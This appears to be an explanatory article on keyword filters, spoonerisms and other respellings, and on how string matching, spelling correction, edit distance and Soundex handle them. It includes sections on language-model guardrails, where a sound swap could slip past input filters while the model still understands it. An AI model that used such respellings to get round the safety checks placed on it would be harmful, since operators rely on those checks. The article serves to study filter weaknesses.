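# Sound-swapped spellings, keyword filters and language models

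## Word filters, spoonerisms and where language models meet them

A word filter is software that searches text for words on a list and masks, replaces or blocks any it finds. Forums, chat services and online games use word filters to keep out swearing, insults and spam. Companies now also use them with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A basic filter uses string matching, which compares sequences of characters (strings) regardless of meaning.

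People who want to get a listed word past a keyword filter often change its spelling just enough that the filter finds no match but a human reader still recognizes the word. One old method is the spoonerism, which swaps sounds between words, so that "crushing blow" becomes "blushing crow". Many people can still work out the original phrase. A language model may be able to as well, in which case a word filter placed in front of the model would miss words that the model understands.

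### What a word filter does

On Discourse, the software behind many web forums, an administrator writes the filter's word list. Discourse's reference guide to watched words gives a limit of 2,000 entries for each kind of action. The chat service Discord limits each custom rule to 1,000 terms of up to 60 characters, and also offers ready-made lists of insults, sexual terms and severe profanity. Discord doesn't publish those lists, so that people can't easily study them for gaps.

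When a message arrives, the software searches it for each entry. Discord's matching ignores capital letters but not spaces, so the entry "Test Filter" catches "test filter" but misses "testfilter". An entry of several words matches only as a whole, so "this is bananas" doesn't catch a message that contains only "is bananas". An administrator can loosen the match with an asterisk, which stands for any further letters. The entry "cat\*" catches "caterpillar", and "\*cat\*" also catches unintended words such as "locate". Some filters also accept regular expressions, which can describe a set of strings with one pattern, such as "colour" with or without the "u".

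Word boundaries also cause problems for filters. On Discourse's own forum, a user complained that the entry "test" failed to match when Chinese characters were directly next to it. Another user replied that this was expected, because a filter that ignored word boundaries would also flag harmless longer words that contain a listed word.

The settings determine what happens after a match. Discourse can reject the post, cover the word with black squares, replace it with another word, hold the post until a moderator approves it, or publish it and flag it for review. Discord can block the message, alert the moderators or temporarily bar the sender from talking. The games platform Roblox has long replaced blocked text with a row of hash marks. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) acknowledges that when a player swears while warning a friend about a monster, the friend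 sees only hash marks. Since March 2026, Roblox has instead rephrased profanity in milder words, though the original message still counts as a breach of the rules.

### Spoonerisms

A spoonerism, or sound swap, is an exchange of corresponding sounds between two words or syllables. It is named after William Archibald Spooner (1844–1930), Warden of New College, Oxford, who had a reputation for such slips. But Anderson-Talbi (2017), in *William Archibald Spooner and his Spoonerisms*, gives the rule of thumb that the more ridiculous an example is, the more likely it is that someone made it up. Word Histories' *origin of 'spoonerism' (unintentional interchange of sounds)* (2017) traces the word to an 1895 newspaper and reprints an obituary of Spooner that quotes the Oxford dictionary's definition, with "blushing crow" as its first example.

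"Corresponding" in that definition means that sounds swap with sounds from the same part of another syllable. Linguists divide a syllable into an onset, the consonants before the vowel, and a rime, the vowel and whatever follows it. In "blow", the onset is "bl" and the rime is "ow". Onsets swap with onsets, as when "bunny rabbit" becomes "runny babbit", and vowels swap with vowels, as when "fish and tackle" becomes "fash and tickle". Sayeed (2015), in *Twerking sheep*, shows that nearly every other part of the syllable can swap too, including closing consonants ("tap stobs" for "tab stops"), rimes ("a hunk of jeep" for "a heap of junk") and whole syllables ("kisstomary to cuss" for "customary to kiss"). But an opening consonant doesn't swap with a closing one, so "fish and tackle" doesn't become "fit and shackle".

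When an onset has several consonants, a spoonerism can swap the whole cluster or only part of it. "Sweater drying" becomes "dreater swying" when the whole clusters swap, and "brake fluid" becomes "blake fruid" when only the second consonants do. If one word starts with a vowel, the other word's onset can move to it, so "monkey's uncle" becomes "unkey's muncle".

Much of the evidence for these rules comes from the linguist Victoria Fromkin, who spent three years recording slips of the tongue with the help of colleagues and friends. In *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances* (Fromkin, 1971), she concluded from more than 600 slips that swapped sounds almost always come from the same position in their syllables, and that the result keeps to sound sequences the language allows. She did not treat the collection as a random sample, because many slips go unheard and others happen when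 nobody can write them down. She also left out deliberate spoonerisms, remarking only that they usually follow the same rules as accidental ones. That remark is useful for filters because a spoonerism meant to get past one is deliberate. If its writer follows the rules, a reader who suspects a swap has only a few possibilities to try.

### "Crushing blow" and "blushing crow"

Suppose a forum has put "crushing blow" on its list of blocked phrases, and a member writes, "Losing the final was a blushing crow." The onsets "cr" and "bl" have swapped, and the rest of each word is unchanged. The filter searches for the exact thirteen characters of "crushing blow", including the space, doesn't find them, and lets the post through. A reader sees that the sentence makes no sense, perhaps says it aloud, and gets the joke.

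In this unusually neat case, both new words are ordinary English words in their usual spelling, and together they use the same twelve letters as the old ones. Many swaps are messier. "Runny babbit" includes a word that isn't in any dictionary, and "loving shepherd" has to be respelled to become "shoving leopard". Sounds can be swapped within a word of several syllables, as when "pancakes" becomes "canpakes", but a one-syllable word needs a second word to swap with.

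### Other ways to respell a word

A respelling is any deliberate change to a word's written form that leaves a reader able to recover it, that is, to work out the intended word. Sound swaps are one kind. The other common kinds, applied to the same phrase, look like this:

- Look-alike characters: "cru5hing bl0w"
- Inserted symbols: "crush\*ing bl-ow"
- Dropped letters: "crshing blw"
- Phonetic spelling: "krushing bloe"
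- Code words: "a rainy Tuesday", if the people talking have agreed that it means a crushing blow

*ContiGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting toxic text whose writers keep changing their spelling, similarly lists insertions, removals, repeated letters, look-alikes, masked letters and swaps. Its swaps exchange two neighbouring letters within one word, as in "bolw" for "blow", so they are not spoonerisms.

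The first four kinds on the list above leave a visible oddity, such as a digit in the middle of a word or a word that isn't in the dictionary, which can prompt a person or program to look again. Code words leave no such trace, but they work only between people who already share the code. A good sound swap, such as "blushing crow", would pass a spelling checker, and someone who has never seen it can still work it out because everything needed to undo the swap is on the page. The phrase is odd only in its meaning, which a string search doesn't check.

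### Language models and tokens

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a piece of text continues. It answers a question by predicting a likely next piece, adding it to the text, and repeating. To predict well, it has to learn a lot about which words belong together and what people tend to mean by them. That includes some familiarity with typos, slang and wordplay, because the text it learned from is full of them.

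Before text reaches most language models, other software cuts it into tokens, which are chunks of characters, often a whole word or part of one. The model receives each token as a single unit, not letter by letter. A common word is often one token, but an unusual spelling usually breaks into several short ones, so a model can receive quite different input for "crushing" and "cru5hing" even though they look almost the same to a person.

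*Broken-Token* (2025) observes that altered characters can hide a text's meaning from a safety filter while the model can still process it. It proposes to catch such text by counting characters per token, treating text that splits into very short tokens as suspicious. This method would presumably not flag "blushing crow", which consists of two normal words and should split the way normal words do.

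### Three places for a check

A safety check on a language model can run on the user's text before the model receives it, inside the model, or on the model's answer before the user sees it.

The first and last are separate pieces of software and can be plain word filters. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to language models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, a customer can list up to 10,000 items of no more than three words each, and Bedrock looks for exact matches in users' prompts and the model's responses. The customer chooses separately for prompts and responses whether Bedrock blocks matching text or only reports it. AWS suggests listing competitors' names as well as profanity, so many of these lists may have nothing to do with safety. Microsoft offers an equivalent for the OpenAI models it hosts, and customers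 can enter each item as an exact match or a regular expression, according to its *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI*.

The software at either end can also be a moderation model, a model trained to judge whether text breaks a policy. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes models that check both prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade what they find as safe, low, medium or high. If a prompt fails the check, the service returns an error message. If an answer fails, the service usually withholds it, but if it is sending the answer piece by piece, the text stops partway through. If the filter breaks down or takes too long, the request goes through unfiltered, and Microsoft advises developers to check for that.

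The check inside the model comes from refusal training, which teaches a language model to decline certain requests. Developers show the model many requests it should decline, paired with suitable replies, or reward it for declining them, until it also declines new requests of the same sort. Refusal then depends on how the model interprets the text, not on a list of words, so a model that recovers "crushing blow" from "blushing crow" can respond to the intended phrase. Recovering the phrase does not guarantee that the model will decline as reliably as it would with the normal spelling.

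An operator who wants a chatbot to avoid the subject of crushing blows might filter both user messages and the chatbot's answers for the phrase "crushing blow". If a user asks about a "blushing crow", the input filter finds no match. The model may or may not recognize the intended phrase, and if it does, it may or may not decline to answer. If it answers and writes "crushing blow" in the usual spelling, the output filter catches it.

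Few operators need to rely on a word list alone. AWS, for example, offers word filters alongside filters for harmful content and for whole topics, such as illegal investment advice in a bank's chatbot. Roblox says its small specialised models are good at finding listed words but bad at reasoning about terms that are still changing, while very large models reason better but are too slow for live chat and often flag harmless messages. Its filter now sends a message to a very large model only when the small ones are unsure. Roblox reports that this combination is better at spotting letters replaced by numbers or symbols. It is less clear whether a spoonerism such as "blushing crow" would make a small model unsure, and so reach the large one.

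## How users respell filtered words, and what is recorded of sound swaps

Wikipedia's article on spoonerisms states that people deliberately use them to get words past filters. The claim has no footnote or example, although much of the surrounding article has plenty of both. Wikipedia's article on word filters lists several ways of getting around them, such as misspelling a word or putting symbols between its letters, but doesn't mention spoonerisms.

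Published studies of filter evasion in games, on social media and in large collections of online comments contain very few sound swaps. The clearest case is "blink in lio", which TikTok users write instead of "link in bio". It is still plausible that users swap sounds to get past filters, since anyone who knows what a spoonerism is could think of doing so.

### Two million Roblox messages

Roblox's chat filter long replaced blocked text with hash marks. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) studied which harmful messages got past the filter and what users did after it blocked a message. Roblox gives researchers no way to download chat, so the team joined public servers and recorded the screen. They collected 336 hours of video in 2024 and 2025 from four popular games, each with one setting for players aged nine and over and another for players aged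 thirteen and over.

Text-recognition software extracted 2,040,839 messages by 105,214 users from the video. The team checked the software against two hours of video transcribed by hand and found that it had recovered about 92% of the messages. Roblox had masked some or all of the text in 88,273 messages, about 4% of the total. The recordings show only what other players saw, so they don't reveal the masked words.

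To study evasion, the team picked out users with at least seven masked messages and read their full chat histories. They sampled across the four games and stopped when reading more users no longer turned up new techniques. By then they had read 12,612 messages from 94 users, and they sorted the techniques into six kinds:

- splitting a word or message over several lines
- rewording the blocked message
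- altering the spelling of a word
- using code words or abbreviations
- leet, which replaces letters with digits or symbols that resemble them
- probing, which means trying different versions to find out what the filter allows

Splitting was the most frequent. Sound swaps are not among the six, and none of the examples in the paper is one.

This evidence is weaker than two million messages might suggest, because the team looked for evasion techniques in the messages of only 94 people, all of whom the filter had caught repeatedly. A player whose sound swaps always got through might have had no masked messages, and so would not have qualified. The readers could also only record swaps they noticed. They acknowledge that they may have missed some of the younger players' slang, and a sound swap like "blushing crow" is easier to overlook than a character substitution like "cru5hing bl0w".

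The transcription may also have lost some respellings, because the team removed repeats by deleting messages that were more than 85% alike. By the paper's similarity formula, "crushing blow" and "crushing bl0w" are 92% alike, so this step could have deleted one of them. It would probably have kept a sound swap, since "blushing crow" is only 69% like "crushing blow" if the characters have to match in order.

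To find out what the filter misses, the team split the text into blocks of 50 messages and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, pick out the unsafe blocks, because there was far too much text to read. The model had given the best balance of results among four tested on 2,000 hand-labelled blocks, but only about 32% of the blocks it flagged were unsafe. It found 71.43% of the unsafe blocks according to most of the paper, and 72.4% according to one passage.

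The false alarms mostly added to the team's work, because people then checked a sample of the flagged blocks by hand. The misses matter more, because the model overlooked more than a quarter of the unsafe blocks. The team therefore treats its findings as a lower bound on how much harmful chat got through. Neither kind of error much affects the findings on the six evasion techniques, because the team chose the 94 users by their masked messages, without using the model.

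The recordings also come from before March 2026, when Roblox began rephrasing profanity instead of masking it. Players who saw a row of hash marks knew immediately that a message had failed, and many of the techniques Kaushik and Hasan describe are ways of trying the same message again. Players may behave differently when the filter rewrites their words.

When Nintendo Switch Sports came out in 2022, the games site Kotaku found that players could get some blocked words past the name filter using digits and extra letters. Some players also combined a harmless-looking name with a harmless title from the game's menu, so that the two were suggestive only together. The article mentions no sound swaps.

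### "Blink in lio"

Algospeak means the substitute words, spellings and emojis that people use on social media when they think an algorithm will suppress the normal ones. TikTok users have called the pandemic a "panini" and TikTok the "clock app".

In June and July 2022, researchers at Gordon College, Washington and Lee University and Carnegie Mellon University interviewed 19 TikTok creators about why they used algospeak. The researchers compiled 70 common examples of it from news articles and social media, then searched TikTok for people who used them. They wrote to 198 creators. The 19 who took part were 19 to 32 years old, and most lived in the United States.

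One of the 70 examples, "blink in lio" for "link in bio", is a sound swap. Creators say "link in bio" to send viewers to the web address on their profile page, which often leads to a shop or another platform. Three of the 19 creators were included in the study because they had used "blink in lio". One promoted a business, one promoted products, and one coached people in using TikTok.

"Blink in lio" is a slightly irregular spoonerism of "link in bio". A straight exchange of the onsets of "link" and "bio" would give "bink in lio", but this version also keeps the "l" in "link", which produces a real word. The interview study's list doesn't sort its entries by type of wordplay, and the public broadcaster PBA's *Is social media censorship unaliving language* groups the phrase with rhymes and homophones, so a search of the research for "spoonerism" could easily miss it.

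It is less clear whether there was a filter to avoid. According to PBA, creators believe that TikTok suppresses links to other platforms. TikTok publishes no official list of banned words, so creators guess and share their guesses. Some Instagram users had the same worry. The marketing newsletter The Viral Venti, in *Is Your "Link in Bio" Caption Costing You Clicks?*, lists "blink in lio" among the workarounds there. It also quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, saying that "link in bio" doesn't affect how many people see a post. If he is right, Instagram had no filter on the phrase for these users to avoid.

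The 19 creators had mostly learned what to avoid by trial and error, after TikTok removed their videos or showed them to fewer people. Most concluded that TikTok was searching their captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords. Many believed their videos about subjects such as sex education or LGBTQ life broke no rules, and complained that TikTok ignored context. One creator said TikTok removed a video about sexual assault as harassment because it contained the word "harassment". Many also noticed that TikTok came to recognize popular substitutes, so people had to invent new ones.

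These interviews are weak evidence of how common sound swaps are. The researchers wanted to know why people use algospeak, and they found participants by searching for terms that were already well known. Those terms would not have included a swap that one person made up for one post.

Calhoun and Fawcett, in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (2023), describe a wider range of wordplay on TikTok, in which creators alter sounds, word forms, meanings, spellings and gestures. They compare its effect to that of an avoidance register, a way of speaking people use to avoid taboo words. Sound swaps would fit that description, but so would many other kinds of wordplay.

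### Collections of respellings and blocked words

Researchers have also built much larger collections of respellings people write online, but their methods tend to exclude sound swaps from the start.

In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) extracted more than 600,000 respellings from over 18 million sentences. They chose nine datasets that were likely to contain offensive text, because people have more reason to disguise words there. Their program processes one word at a time, giving each a code that keeps the opening letter or letters and turns the later consonants into digits, with similar sounds sharing a digit. It matches two words as possible versions of each other if they have the same code and a small edit distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For example, "dirrrty" has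 the same code as "dirty" and an edit distance of two.

This method assumes that a respelling sounds like the original, but a sound swap changes the sound, usually at the start of the word, where the code has to match exactly. "Crushing" and "blushing" begin with different letters, so the program would never match them. At its loosest setting, it might pick up both words of a vowel swap such as "fash and tickle", but it would record "fash" as a version of "fish" and "tickle" as a version of "tackle" without linking the two changes. The 18 million sentences could therefore contain hundreds of spoonerisms like "blushing crow" and the collection would include none of them.

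Le and colleagues found that people respell words in more varied ways than the rule-based programs researchers had built to imitate them. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), another database of human respellings, also covers only changes to a word's characters.

Operators' lists of blocked words can also record respellings, since an operator who notices a popular one can add it. Citizen Lab's *Keyword Censorship in Chinese Mobile Games* (2017) examines more than 180,000 blocked keywords from over 200 games. China requires games companies to submit their keyword lists to regulators, but there is no central list to copy, so each company has to decide much of what it blocks.

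The researchers sorted a random sample of 7,000 keywords by subject. According to a summary published by Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, about 51% of the keywords were about social matters such as gambling, illicit goods and rival companies, 17% were about technology or were web addresses, and 15% were political. Because these categories don't cover spelling, they can't show how many of the entries are respellings, let alone sound swaps. The puns that Chinese internet users are well known for using to dodge censorship typically replace a character with another that sounds the same or nearly the same, and don't swap sounds. A company would also add a sound swap to its list only after someone had noticed it.

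### Sound swaps before word filters

People used sound swaps to disguise rude remarks long before keyword filters existed. François Rabelais included one in his 16th-century novel *Pantagruel*. Swapping the "f" of "folle" and the "m" of "messe" turns "femme folle à la messe", a madwoman at Mass, into a remark about her backside. The French call this a contrepèterie. Rabelais printed both versions, but people who tell contrepèteries today usually say only the innocent one and let the listener work out the other.

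Vietnamese has a similar game called nói lái. In one well-known example, "đầu tiên" ("first") becomes "tiền đâu" ("where's the money?"). The consonants and vowels of the two syllables change places while the tones stay where they were. It works as a joke about officials who expect a bribe before doing anything else.

In Thailand, where sound swapping is called kham phuan, the risk of accidental swaps has affected polite speech. Siriwatananawin (2013), in *Spoonerism*, cites a 1994 government guide to polite and royal Thai that warns against phrases that would become rude if someone swapped their sounds. Its list includes a common way of saying "seven kinds" and the ordinary word for bean sprouts, and it advises anyone counting eight animals to say "four pairs". The guide is stricter than any word filter described so far, because it rejects phrases that are innocent as they stand.

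Thai also has whole spoken codes built on sound swaps. The most widely used is Luu, which Siriwatananawin believes gay and transgender Thais created three or four decades before 2013. It works on every syllable. To turn "nok bin" ("bird" and "fly") into Luu, a speaker goes through five steps:

1. Put "luu" in front of each syllable: "luu nok, luu bin".
2. Give each "luu" the same tone as the syllable after it.
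3. Give it the same final consonant: "luuk nok, luun bin".
4. Make its vowel as short or as long as the other vowel: "luk nok, lun bin".
5. Swap the vowels in each pair: "lok nuk, lin bun".

The steps work on foreign words too, so "kimchi" becomes "lim kum li chu". Syllables that already start with "l" or "r" take "suu" instead of "luu".

Speakers use Luu for gossip, complaints and secrets in front of people who aren't supposed to understand. Some of those people try to undo the swaps, so fluent speakers talk faster than they do in ordinary Thai. They can also apply the swaps to English or Japanese, which shuts out more listeners.

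People use Luu to hide words from other people, whereas someone evading a word filter wants people to understand and only the software to miss the word. A string filter with "nok bin" on its list would find no match in "lok nuk lin bun", but most people on a public forum wouldn't understand it either. Contrepèterie and nói lái are closer to filter evasion, because the audience is meant to get the joke while the speaker can deny having said anything improper. They show that people can hide a phrase this way and still expect others to recover it, but not whether people often do it to get past software.

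In *Misspelling Semantics in Thai*, Nakwijit and Purver (2022) analysed the intentions behind internet users' misspellings, on the theory that many carry meaning and are not just mistakes. If Thai writers use kham phuan (Thai sound-swapping wordplay) online, a corpus like this might contain examples.

### Why sound swaps may be rare

A sound swap takes more work than most respellings. Changing a letter in "blow" to a digit alters only that word, but a sound swap needs a second word, which changes too. "Crushing" works well, since "crushing blow" becomes "blushing crow". "Heavy blow" becomes "bleavy how", and a reader will probably pronounce "how" as in "how are you" and fail to recover "blow". The writer then has to find a better spelling or a different adjective, which is hard to do while typing in the middle of a game.

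The reader also has to notice the swap, and "blushing crow" may just look like nonsense or a private joke. "Blink in lio" avoids this problem because "link in bio" is a stock phrase that many TikTok users know well and usually see at the point in a video where they expect it. Once enough people know "blink in lio", readers can understand it like any other code word, without undoing the swap.

Sound swaps also don't translate. Deutsche Welle, Germany's international broadcaster, publishes in 32 languages and has had videos about drug policy and extremism flagged on TikTok. It mainly uses symbols, numbers and asterisks to avoid this, according to *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*. Erika Marzano, its audience development manager, says her team avoids substitute words because they can be specific to one language, culture or group. Sound swaps would have the same drawback,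 because each language would need its own and some phrases wouldn't have a good one.

Sound swaps may be more common than the published research suggests. A researcher can search for digits in the middle of words, but a swap made of two ordinary words looks like any other text. To find such swaps in a large collection of chat, someone would have to take pairs of nearby words, undo each possible swap and check whether a filter would block the result, which none of these studies did.

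## Why string matching misses a sound swap

An exact search for "crushing blow" doesn't find "blushing crow". Programmers have several ways to loosen a search, each of which ignores some kind of difference, such as a digit in place of a letter. None of the standard methods handles sound swaps well, and the loosest ones block a lot of harmless text before they catch "blushing crow".

### Patterns and clean-up

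A regular expression can allow for stretched words. In the pattern "crushing blo+w", the plus sign means "one or more of the previous letter", so the pattern also matches "crushing blooow". An administrator who has thought of the sound swap can write "(cr|bl)ushing (cr|bl)ow", where the upright bar means "or". This matches "blushing crow", as well as "crushing crow" and "blushing blow". But it covers only one swap of one phrase, so it is just a compact way to add "blushing crow" to the list.

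Many filters also use normalisation, which converts variant spellings to a standard form before matching. The simplest kind deletes everything except letters. It turns "crush\*ing bl-ow" into "crushingblow", which matches the list entry once the filter removes the space from that entry too. Another kind uses a table of look-alike characters to turn "5" into "s" and "0" into "o", so "cru5hing bl0w" becomes "crushing blow".

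Replacing symbols and digits with letters doesn't help with "blushing crow", which contains neither. Deleting the space gives "blushingcrow", with the letters still in the wrong order. Deleting spaces also creates false matches. If "cat" is on the list, the filter will find it in "music attracts".

### Spelling correction

A spelling corrector could repair a message before the filter searches it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* that correctors find most errors by looking for words that aren't in the dictionary, then consider real words with similar spellings. This works reasonably well on "crshing blw", although the corrector has to use context to choose between "blow" and "blew".

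"Blushing" and "crow" are both in the dictionary, so a basic corrector leaves them alone. Ordinary typing errors cause the same problem. Jurafsky and Martin cite estimates that 25% to 40% of spelling errors are real words, such as "minuets" for "minutes". To find these errors, a corrector has to treat every word as a possible mistake.

One way to do this is to treat the typed sentence, X, as a possibly distorted version of an intended sentence, W. The corrector generates candidates for W and gives each one a score:

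score = P(X | W) × P(W)

P(W) is the probability of someone writing the candidate sentence, and P(X | W) is the probability of that sentence coming out as X. "Crushing blow" would have a high P(W) because it is a common phrase. But a classic 1991 version of this method would not include it among its candidates, because it assumes at most one wrong word per sentence and commonly checks only words one edit (a single-character change) away. "Blushing crow" has two wrong words, each two edits from the right one.

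A programmer could allow more errors, but the number of candidate corrections would grow quickly. The corrector would also have to assign a higher probability to two unusual typing errors than to the writer having meant "blushing crow".

Jurafsky and Martin say that newer correctors check one word at a time, so they can fix several errors in a sentence. That doesn't solve the problem either, because both words in "blushing crow" have to change to give "crushing blow". Changing only one gives "crushing crow" or "blushing blow", which make no more sense than the original.

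A spelling corrector may not undo a sound swap even when the swap produces a non-word. In "runny babbit", a corrector would flag "babbit" and might change it to "rabbit". The result, "runny rabbit", would still get past a filter that lists "bunny rabbit".

### Edit distance

A filter can skip the dictionary and block anything within a certain edit distance of a listed phrase. Turning "crushing blow" into "blushing crow" takes four edits: "c" to "b", "r" to "l", "b" to "c" and "l" to "r".

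A filter for "crushing blow" must allow four single-letter edits to catch the sound swap "blushing crow". The harmless phrase "brushing snow" is only three edits away ("b" for "c", "s" for "b" and "n" for "l"), so that filter blocks it too. Lowering the limit to three edits misses the swap and still blocks "brushing snow".

Edit distance overestimates how much a sound swap changes because it has no operation for moving letters. Some versions count swapping two neighbouring letters as one edit, so "bolw" is one edit from "blow". But when "crushing blow" becomes "blushing crow", the "cr" moves nine characters to the right, so the distance is still four.

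Comparing one word at a time is no better. "Crow" is two edits from "blow", but so are "how", "now", "know" and "show". A forum filter that blocked every word within two edits of "blow" would block much ordinary conversation.

### Phonetic codes

Since a sound swap rearranges sounds, it might seem sensible to compare sounds instead of letters. Soundex, a code for filing surnames by how they sound, is a well-known way to do that. It puts Smith and Smyth under the same code, so someone searching old US census records can find a relative whose name the census taker spelled differently. The rules in the National Archives' guide, *The Soundex Indexing System*, work like this:

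1. Keep the first letter.
2. Ignore any later a, e, i, o, u, h, w or y.
3. Turn the other letters into digits: b, f, p and v become 1; c, g, j, k, q, s, x and z become 2; d and t become 3; l becomes 4; m and n become 5; and r becomes 6.
4. Count double letters, or neighbouring letters with the same digit, only once. Letters with an "h" or "w" between them count as neighbours, but letters with a vowel between them don't.
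5. Stop after three digits, or add zeros to make three.

In "crushing", the "c" stays, "r" gives 6, "s" gives 2 and "n" gives 5. The "g" would give another 2, but the code has only three digits, so it is C625. "Blow" has only an "l" to convert, so its code is B400.

The Soundex codes for "blushing crow" are B425 and C600. Neither is the same as C625 or B400, the codes for "crushing blow", so a filter that looks for equal codes finds no match. The codes still show the swap, because C6 and B4 have changed places. A filter designed to reverse sound swaps could look for that, but ordinary Soundex matching doesn't.

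This table compares "crushing blow" with some other phrases:

| Phrase | Edits from "crushing blow" | Soundex codes |
|---|---|---|
| crushing blow | 0 | C625 B400 |
| krushing bloe | 2 | K625 B400 |
| rushing flow | 2 | R252 F400 |
| brushing snow | 3 | B625 S500 |
| blushing crow | 4 | B425 C600 |
| crossing bell | 5 | C625 B400 |

The only other phrase with the same codes as "crushing blow" is "crossing bell", which users of a railway forum might need. Soundex even misses "krushing", which sounds exactly like "crushing", because it keeps the first letter as written. Metaphone, a later code with more rules about English pronunciation, gives a hard "c" and a "k" the same symbol, so it matches those two spellings, but it still wouldn't match "crushing" with "blushing".

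Soundex does catch some other kinds of sound swap. It ignores vowels after the first letter, so "hit pot" and "hot pit" are both H300 P300. It gives "b" and "p" the same digit, so "tap stobs" and "tab stops" are both T100 S312. But "heat pad" is also H300 P300, so a filter that used Soundex to block "hit pot" would also block "heat pad".

Phonetic matching has caused false alarms in practice. In 2008, the free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name because its filter matched the sound of the first syllable to a swear word. The town had to add its name to a list of exceptions.

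### Adding the swap to the list

An administrator who spots "blushing crow" can add it to the list. This would block little legitimate writing, because hardly anyone needs to write about blushing crows. But "crushing blow" can be swapped in other ways. Exchanging only the first consonants gives "brushing clow", and exchanging only the second ones gives "clushing brow". Exchanging "ush" and "ow" gives "crowing blush". Listing the original and all four swaps would take five entries per phrase, so Discourse's limit of 2,000 entries would cover only 400 such phrases.

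The problem is worse if the list contains single words. If "blow" is forbidden, its swapped form depends on the word next to it. "Crushing blow" becomes "blushing crow", "sharp blow" becomes "blarp show", and "terrible blow" becomes "blerrible tow". An administrator who added "crow", "show" and "tow" to the list would ban ordinary words from every message on the forum, including messages about birds, television and broken-down cars.

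Most other respellings leave everything a filter needs inside one word. A filter can catch "bl0w" in any sentence if that spelling is on its list or if it converts zeros to the letter "o". A sound swap moves part of the forbidden word into a different word, and a filter that checks each word separately cannot rejoin the two parts.

### The Scunthorpe problem

When a filter blocks innocent text because a listed word appears inside a longer one, programmers call it the Scunthorpe problem, after a town in northern England whose name contains a swear word. The RISKS Digest (April 1996), an online forum about computer failures, reported that when a resident, Doug Blackie, tried to register with the internet provider AOL, its software rejected "Scunthorpe" as his home town but accepted "Sconthorpe".

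*What Made Scunthorpe Famous* (Smith, 2016) reports that when the local newspaper asked AOL about it, a spokeswoman replied that AOL had "renamed the town in order not to cause offense" and that its technicians were working to remove the block. Smith gives several other examples. Google's SafeSearch, which hides explicit search results, hid the Sussex Archaeological Society because "Sussex" contains "sex". The Horniman Museum in London had email problems because its own spam filter treated the museum's name as "horny man".

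Filters that replace words can cause stranger errors. In 2001, Yahoo's email service replaced "eval", a command in the programming language JavaScript, with "review". It did this inside longer words too, so "medieval" became "medireview".

If AOL had matched only whole words, its filter would have accepted Scunthorpe, but it would also have let through a swear word with any extra letter attached.

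Whole-word matching also doesn't distinguish between a word's different meanings. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examines filters for language models' training text. One filter removes any text that contains a word from a list of sexual terms, regardless of context. Such a filter could easily remove medical advice.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is forbidden text that a filter lets through, and a false alarm is innocent text that it blocks. Loosening a filter's matching rules usually reduces misses but increases false alarms.

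The numbers in this edit-distance example are invented. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts, and 100 of them contain the forbidden phrase "crushing blow" in some form. Of these, 80 use the normal spelling, 15 change one or two characters, and 5 swap the sounds to make "blushing crow".

| Edits allowed | Forbidden posts missed (of 100) | Innocent posts blocked (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
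| 2 | 5 | 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 90 |
| 4 | 0 | 250 |

Allowing two edits seems worthwhile here because it catches 15 more forbidden posts, although it also blocks 30 innocent ones. Allowing a third edit blocks another 60 innocent posts and catches nothing new. Allowing a fourth catches the five sound swaps, but then fewer than three in ten of the blocked posts are forbidden.

Researchers usually describe this trade-off using precision, the share of blocked posts that are forbidden, and recall, the share of forbidden posts that the filter blocks. In the invented example, going from zero edits to four raises recall from 80% to 100% and lowers precision from 100% to 29%. When the news site CNET asked Google's Matt Cutts in 2004 about sites like the Sussex one, he replied that Google looked for "the best trade-off of precision, recall and safety". He added that people who turned on SafeSearch mostly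 didn't mind it being cautious.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends partly on their consequences. Thirty false alarms may not matter much if a moderator reviews each blocked post within minutes, but they matter a lot more if each one stops somebody from opening an account.

Some filters block harmless words and also miss misspellings of them. In May 2020, Twitter's filter against pornography kept the name of Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, off its list of trending topics while he was dominating the news. Misspellings such as "#cummnings" appeared on the list instead, according to a Guardian report quoted in Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*.

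Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, found the same combination on a larger scale. They tested AutoMod, the chat filter on the streaming site Twitch, by sending more than 107,000 comments in chats only they could see. Even at its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful comments. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages it had missed, AutoMod blocked all of those messages. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people.

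AutoMod uses machine learning, not just a word list, but these results suggest that it still relies heavily on particular words. Changing how strict it is wouldn't fix that. To reduce misses and false alarms together, a filter needs better information about what a message means.

Even then, some of the trade-off remains. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested trained models on tweets in several languages and found no setting that gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model from 2025, had the same problem.

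### What string matching does well

String matching is fast and costs almost nothing. An ordinary computer can check a short message against thousands of entries in less than a millisecond. *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025), a study of moderating messages on the Ethereum blockchain, measured how long language models took to judge a message of 1,000 bytes (roughly 1,000 English letters). The average ranged from 0.6 seconds for GPT-4.1 to 13.3 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4. At the study's prices, a million such messages would have cost about $35 with the cheapest model, Gemma 3 27B, and $4,450 with the most expensive, Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are older models, and most chat messages are much shorter, but even half a second is a noticeable delay in a live chat.

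A word filter also gives the same result every time it checks the same message against the same list. If it raises a false alarm, an administrator can see which entry caused it and change that entry. That is much harder with a trained model, which may have no single rule behind its decision.

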